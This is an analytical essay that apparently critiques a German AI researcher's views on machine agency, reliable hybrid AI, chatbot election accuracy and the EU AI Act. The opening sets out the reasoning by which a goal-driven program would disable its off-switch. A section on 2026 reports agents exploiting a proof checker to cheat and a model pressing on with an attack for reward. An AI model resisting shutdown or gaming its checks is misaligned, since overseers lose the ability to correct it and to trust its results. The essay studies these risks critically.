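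Suppose a program always chooses whatever makes it most likely to finish its task, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off too early. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing is 90 per cent. If disabling the switch takes some time and lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, its chance of finishing is 99 per cent, so it disables the switch. It will do this whenever disabling the switch reduces its chance of success by less than the risk of interruption does. The calculation involves no fear of death. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task, so such a program would tend to acquire those too. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off.

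In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of this. In simplified worlds with certain symmetries, avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most possible goals, because a machine that has shut down has few options left. But the theorem is about machines that act optimally, and training does not produce those. A language model also has no line of code that specifies its goal. Developers train it to predict text and then reward it for many different tasks, so it may not pursue any single aim consistently enough for the argument to apply.

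Designers can also change the calculation by building machines that are uncertain about what people want, as Russell proposes. Suppose a planned step has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the owner 10 points and a 40 per cent chance of losing them 10. Acting at once gains 2 points on average. If the owner can veto a harmful step and judges correctly, the average gain is 6, so the machine does better by leaving the owner in charge. Whether a machine resists correction thus depends on how people have specified its goal, not on whether it has feelings.

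Karger comes close to conceding this. In the 2024 article, he argues that machines need detailed rules because their strength, endurance and speed differ so much from ours, and that otherwise "a singular optimization criterion" could lead to social disaster. A machine would not need a will to cause such a disaster. Dengel likewise warns that an agent built for efficiency can make excellent local decisions and still push society in a bad direction. Karger does not consider that such a machine might find a way around the rules or the people who enforce them.

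### The evidence of 2026

AI agents did find ways around the rules in 2026. Stockhausen (2026) reports in *100 KI-Agenten von Google* that Google DeepMind had set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs. One found a gap in the system that checked the results, and 27 minutes later the agents had cheated on all the remaining problems. Other agents reported the cheating but could not stop it.

Jonas Geiping, who leads an AI safety research group in Tübingen, described a similar case at an August press briefing recorded in the Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). He explained that reinforcement learning produces very good problem solvers, which sometimes break rules to earn a reward. By his account, logs from the British government's AI safety institute showed that a model wrote that it was probably in a simulation and could go ahead with an attack. It then wrote that its surroundings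 looked like the real internet, but carried on because it could earn points. A model's written reasoning is not always a faithful record, but in this case the behaviour matched it.

Karger could borrow several replies from Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt who spoke at the same briefing as Geiping. According to the Science Media Center transcript, Kersting objected that talk of AI systems "breaking out" humanises them, since they may have no awareness of being locked in. He added that in many of these cases the developers had greatly weakened the safeguards, and that companies preparing to sell shares have money at stake. His objection to the language is fair, but it does not reduce the danger, because a system can get past its limits without being aware of them. His point about safeguards is stronger, since a test with weak safeguards is poor evidence of how a model would fare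 against strong ones. The financial motive explains less, because the logs that Geiping described came from a government institute, which has no shares to sell.

In Karger's terms, the cheating agents were unreliable tools, and the people who built a faulty checking system were responsible for the result. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it does not reduce the danger. Safety then depends on how well people build their checks, and a machine's lack of a will does not make it safer.

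### The harms Karger does take seriously

In the afterword, Karger writes that nobody needs to look after the welfare of machines as people do that of animals, and that destroying one merely wastes resources. In 2024 he added that machines have no right to electricity. His argument rests partly on the fact that nobody can explain feelings physically. He may well be right about today's chatbots, but someone who cannot explain how a brain produces pain cannot prove that a computer never could. Karger himself wrote in 2025 that we do not know how consciousness arises from the body. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German discussion paper with a chapter on artificial consciousness, argue that very large risks deserve serious attention even at low probabilities. One of its co-authors, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called in 2021 for a moratorium until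 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because it could increase suffering enormously.

His worries are about people. In one scenario from the afterword, cameras cover all public space and software reliably recognises who is there and what they are doing. Theft and harassment decline, and citizens feel safer and don't object. The system works perfectly, but Karger asks whether we would then lose the Enlightenment and miss our civil liberties. He also warns that learning systems perpetuate prejudices, and that state censors could use tools designed to detect fake news. By 2026 his main concern was voters who rely on chatbots for political information. He fears an election result that people later regret because they were badly informed, as he says happened with the Brexit referendum of 2016.

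Two public appeals in 2023 raised much larger fears. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* that Musk and others had called on AI laboratories in March to pause the training of new, very powerful systems. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Karger's three FAZ articles all came out later and mention neither appeal. His colleagues at his institute disagree with one another, so their views are not a safe guide to his.

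Within a day of the pause letter's release, Georg Rehm, a principal researcher at DFKI in Berlin, told a mailing list of web researchers that the letter was "nothing but hype" and recommended a critique by the linguist Emily Bender (Rehm, 2023). In an earlier interview with Computerwoche (2015), Wolfgang Wahlster, then the head of DFKI, acknowledged that AI relied on extremely complex software but saw no fundamental problem of a superintelligence developing.

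Antonio Krüger, who now runs DFKI, represented Germany among the 96 experts behind the International AI Safety Report. In DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says that the greatest danger comes from faulty AI systems, which could gradually influence society as they become part of everyday life. The press release also lists a possible loss of human control as a controversial point in the report. The interim version had already described experts as divided on that question. Karger cites that version twice, but only to cast doubt on scaling.

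Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, resembles Karger most in what he wants from AI. In an interview with Müller in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, he defends "weak AI", meaning systems with limited responsibilities whose results experts can check. But for Sonntag, this preference for modest tools is a reason to worry about the systems companies are releasing. He is concerned that "we're deploying increasingly capable systems faster than we can build safeguards", and he cites Stuart Russell's call for a real culture of safety.

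## What he proposes: reliable AI, and the question of European regulation

Karger proposes a research programme as the remedy for unreliable chatbots. In his January 2026 article, he describes two options. Society can persuade every user to check each answer that goes beyond what they already know, or scientists can build AI whose answers people can rely on. He calls the first a cultural problem and the second a scientific one, and prefers the second because changing people's behaviour is expensive and may not work.

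### What 600 million euros would buy

Karger estimates the cost of the cultural route. A campaign warning people about chatbots would have to reach everyone eligible to vote, which was more than 60 million people in the 2025 German federal election. At ten euros per person, it would cost over 600 million euros. He proposes that Germany provide the same sum for research on reliable AI, through a public-private partnership that would invest "primarily in minds". Preparation would take nine months from April 2026 and the work itself two years from January 2027, so voters could use the result during the campaign for the 2029 federal election.

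The cost of an awareness campaign doesn't show what a scientific breakthrough would cost, and Karger admits that nobody can quantify the research costs precisely. Still, 600 million euros is a lot for German AI research. It is about twelve times DFKI's research volume in 2019, and would pay 3,000 researchers 100,000 euros a year each for two years. But according to DFKI's *AI Action Summit*, Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that the EU would mobilise 200 billion euros for trustworthy AI, and 600 million is only 0.3 per cent of that.

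The timetable is tight. The current Bundestag first met on 25 March 2025, and under the constitution the next regular election must take place 46 to 48 months later, between late January and late March 2029. A system finished in December 2028 would reach voters in the middle of the campaign. Outsiders would have hardly any time to test it, which is a poor way to introduce software that people are supposed to trust without checking.

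Nobody seems to have taken up the proposal, and no ministry, party or company announced such a programme in April 2026. Karger's institute, DFKI, would be an obvious candidate for the money, since it is a public-private partnership that depends on project funding. Karger does not name it as the recipient, but it works on the kind of AI he wants Germany to pay for.

The choice is also less stark than Karger makes it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, prepared for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked AI which candidates came closest to his values. Friends who were more involved in local politics endorsed his reasoning. Because Rand had supplied the video, he could check any doubtful claim against it without researching the whole subject or needing an AI that never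 makes mistakes. He warned, however, that AI tends to mirror its users' biases.

### The calculator as a standard

Karger wants AI output to meet the "gold standard" of the pocket calculator, which people trust when they work out whether they can afford a mortgage. But a calculator is reliable only for arithmetic, and the user has to enter the right figures. It correctly gives the monthly payment on a loan of 300,000 euros over 25 years at 4 per cent interest as 1,584 euros. If the borrower types 3 per cent by mistake, it gives 1,423 euros, which is correct for that rate but useless for the decision.

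Voters mostly ask about facts, such as registration deadlines and lists of candidates. These can't be calculated, so somebody has to find them and keep them up to date. Elsewhere in the article, Karger asks that the output match the facts known at the time. People expect the same of a good almanac, which depends on its editors for accuracy.

He promises voters more than facts. They would also learn whether campaign positions are consistent, which claims they can depend on, and which are shallow or "unsuitable for the development of the community". A machine can check consistency up to a point. Suppose a party promises to cut taxes by 20 billion euros, leave spending alone and take on no new debt. If revenue otherwise stays the same, a logic program can prove that the party cannot keep all three promises. But the party will answer that growth will bring in the missing 20 billion, which removes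 the contradiction and leaves a forecast that economists disagree about.

Calling a statement unsuitable for the community is a political judgement, and nobody can show that such a judgement is correct. Karger distinguishes facts from matters of opinion earlier in the article, so by his own account this part of the promise cannot be kept.

Current chatbots do give partisan answers to such questions. DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, cites a study that gave ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek 38 statements from the 2025 federal election edition of the Wahl-O-Mat, an official online questionnaire. The models' responses matched particular parties or camps to differing degrees, and the wording of the prompt could affect the answers. The Wahl-O-Mat itself comes much closer to Karger's standard. It is reliable because it makes no judgements and only counts how often a voter's answers match those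 the parties submitted to the same questions.

### A language model with a logical checker

In the January 2025 article, Karger suggests a hybrid system. A language model first splits the user's request into tasks. Symbolic AI then uses knowledge graphs, which are stored networks of facts, to draw conclusions and verify them. Finally, the language model puts the answer into words.

Suppose a German who turns 18 in June 2029 asks whether she may vote in a federal election in March of that year. The language model turns her question into a formal query containing her date of birth and the type of election. The knowledge graph supplies the date of the election and the minimum age of 18. A logic program works out that she will be 17 and so may not vote, and the language model gives her that answer. If she asks why, the system can show the rule and the facts it used, which is what Karger means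 by output on the basis of reasons.

The language model can still cause an error. If it mistakes the question for one about a municipal election, where several German states let 16-year-olds vote, the logic program will correctly prove the answer to a question she did not ask. Mathematicians face the same risk with machine-checked proofs. The answer will also be wrong, despite a valid deduction, if parliament lowers the voting age and nobody updates the graph.

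Karger's design is close to what his institute calls "neuro-explicit" AI. In DFKI's piece on the Paris AI summit, Krüger, Dengel, Kersting and Philipp Slusallek argue that generative models have fundamental limits and that Europe should combine them with formally provable methods. The idea has worked very well in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its symbolic part deduced everything it could from a figure, and if that didn't solve the problem, a language model added a point or line. Without these additions, the symbolic part solved 14.

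AlphaGeometry divides the work differently from Karger's proposal, however, because its language model supplied steps that the deduction needed but the rules did not provide. In the machine-checked proofs of 2026, language models did even more of the reasoning, and the symbolic program only checked it. These successes therefore support symbolic verification much better than they support Karger's wish to take inference away from the language model.

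Outside mathematics, it is hard to write rules that describe the world. *Erklärbare KI* (Wenke 2026), an interview with Rolf Drechsler, who heads a DFKI research department in Bremen, describes how early researchers defined a chair as something with four legs, a seat and a back. Anyone could follow such rules, but there were soon too many exceptions for them to handle. The field learned this decades ago, and Karger does not explain why the approach would work better now. One possible answer is that language models can help write and maintain the rules, but then somebody has to check them.

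Some of Karger's colleagues nevertheless expect symbolic methods to last. Sonntag told Müller that they will not disappear in the age of large language models. In *Start From the Problem, Not From the Technology*, Müller interviewed Mattis Hartwig of DFKI in Lübeck, who sees symbolic ideas returning inside language-model systems. Chatbots already work this way when they pass a sum to a calculator program or look up a date in a database. In that sense, Karger's hybrid partly exists, although the language model usually controls when the tool is used.

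Research on hallucination, the invention of plausible but false facts, suggests another route to reliability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that developers reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that sometimes answers "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure, and deducting three points for an error. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

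OpenAI's figures from the same time show how much declining to answer can reduce errors. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, while the share of right answers hardly changed. A pocket calculator similarly displays an error instead of a result when someone divides by zero. Declining to answer needs no symbolic AI, but it does little against outdated information, which a model may give confidently.

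### Chatbots and the American midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a large test of Karger's concerns. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported that the study had covered 151,872 answers by late October and that there were significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

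McQue (2026) covered the study for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's figures, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 per cent of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. If errors are independent, a voter who asks ten such questions has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one misleading answer.

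Accuracy varied widely, and depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For one congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

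Other tests found higher rates. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36 per cent of election answers contained at least one factual error. The tests used different questions and counted different faults, so they do not show whether chatbots got better or worse over the year.

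The most encouraging results came from States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search. Their error rates fell from 8.2 and 6.9 per cent in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. The zero somewhat overstates their accuracy, because at least 79 of the 402 later responses were bare lists of links, which make no claims that could be wrong, and the second round covered three states rather than six. Completeness was much worse, with ChatGPT leaving out candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about who was running for governor. In Arizona, where candidates were still filing, every such answer with a written summary was incomplete.

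Trusted data did not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with Democracy Works to display reliable information on registration and polling places. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides for the Washington Post and found that ChatGPT had listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. OpenAI had described the partnership as covering the voting process, while the Post asked about races and candidates. Many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. This matters for Karger's hybrid because a logic program working from those pages would have drawn valid conclusions from false premises.

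So Karger is right that voters should check what chatbots tell them, but most of these errors were about sources and updating, which better inference would not fix. The evidence for Germany is older. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* examined chatbots before the 2024 state elections. It reports that its research made Copilot's safeguards against German-language election misinformation substantially more reliable, so outside testing can evidently improve a product without a new kind of AI.

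### The AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Karger does not seem to have made any dated public statement on it, and neither of his last two FAZ articles mentions it, so his view of the law is unknown.

Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, welcomed the planned special certification of high-risk applications as "really good news" for Europe, as long as it obliges developers to be more transparent and so protects users (*KI-Standort Deutschland*, 2022). He also wrote that a law that restricted innovation too much would be a "real disaster" for the European knowledge economy. In April 2023, he told Table.Media that the EU would have to get at least the United States, and possibly even China, on board (*DFKI CEO*, 2023).

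Krüger already used the German word for tool realism in his 2022 essay, where he made the same point as Karger about dictation. Their shared vocabulary doesn't show that they share an opinion of the Act, since only Krüger has given one. DFKI later tied its research programme to the law. In a 2025 piece, it argued that neuro-explicit systems are well suited to the Act, which it said requires transparency and explainability. However, the Act does not prescribe any technical design, and a provider can try to meet its duties with a pure neural network.

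The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Transparency duties and most rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

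Germany has been slow to do its part under the AI Act, which is to name the authorities and set the penalties. According to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the country missed the August 2025 deadline because its governing coalition had collapsed. The cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 with the Federal Network Agency as the main supervisor. The chamber of commerce DIHK supports the bill's aims but warns of fragmented responsibilities. The Act binds companies directly, even without a German law.

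For chatbots, the Act would meet Karger's concerns only in part. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic images and video so that software can detect them. The marking helps with the photorealistic videos he describes in 2026. These rules do little about users who mistake a supposition for an assertion, since someone who opens ChatGPT knows it is a machine and may believe what it says anyway. The Act also has no rule against displaying the words "thinking process".

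The AI Act's accuracy duty sounds closer to the calculator standard, but it applies only to high-risk systems and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot that happens to answer a voter's question is not intended for that, so it will normally fall outside the list. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act of the European Union* (2024), a summary by a German expert network, notes that the rules for general-purpose models depend on their computing power. Providers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include risks to democratic processes, but no provision obliges them to give a voter the right deadline.

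The Act does more about a fear Karger voiced in 2020, that cameras covering all public space would recognise everyone there. It bans the police from using faces or other biometric features to identify people in public in real time. The police may still do so when searching for missing people, countering terrorist threats or pursuing suspects in serious crimes. Plattform Lernende Systeme lists the incomplete ban among the law's weaknesses.
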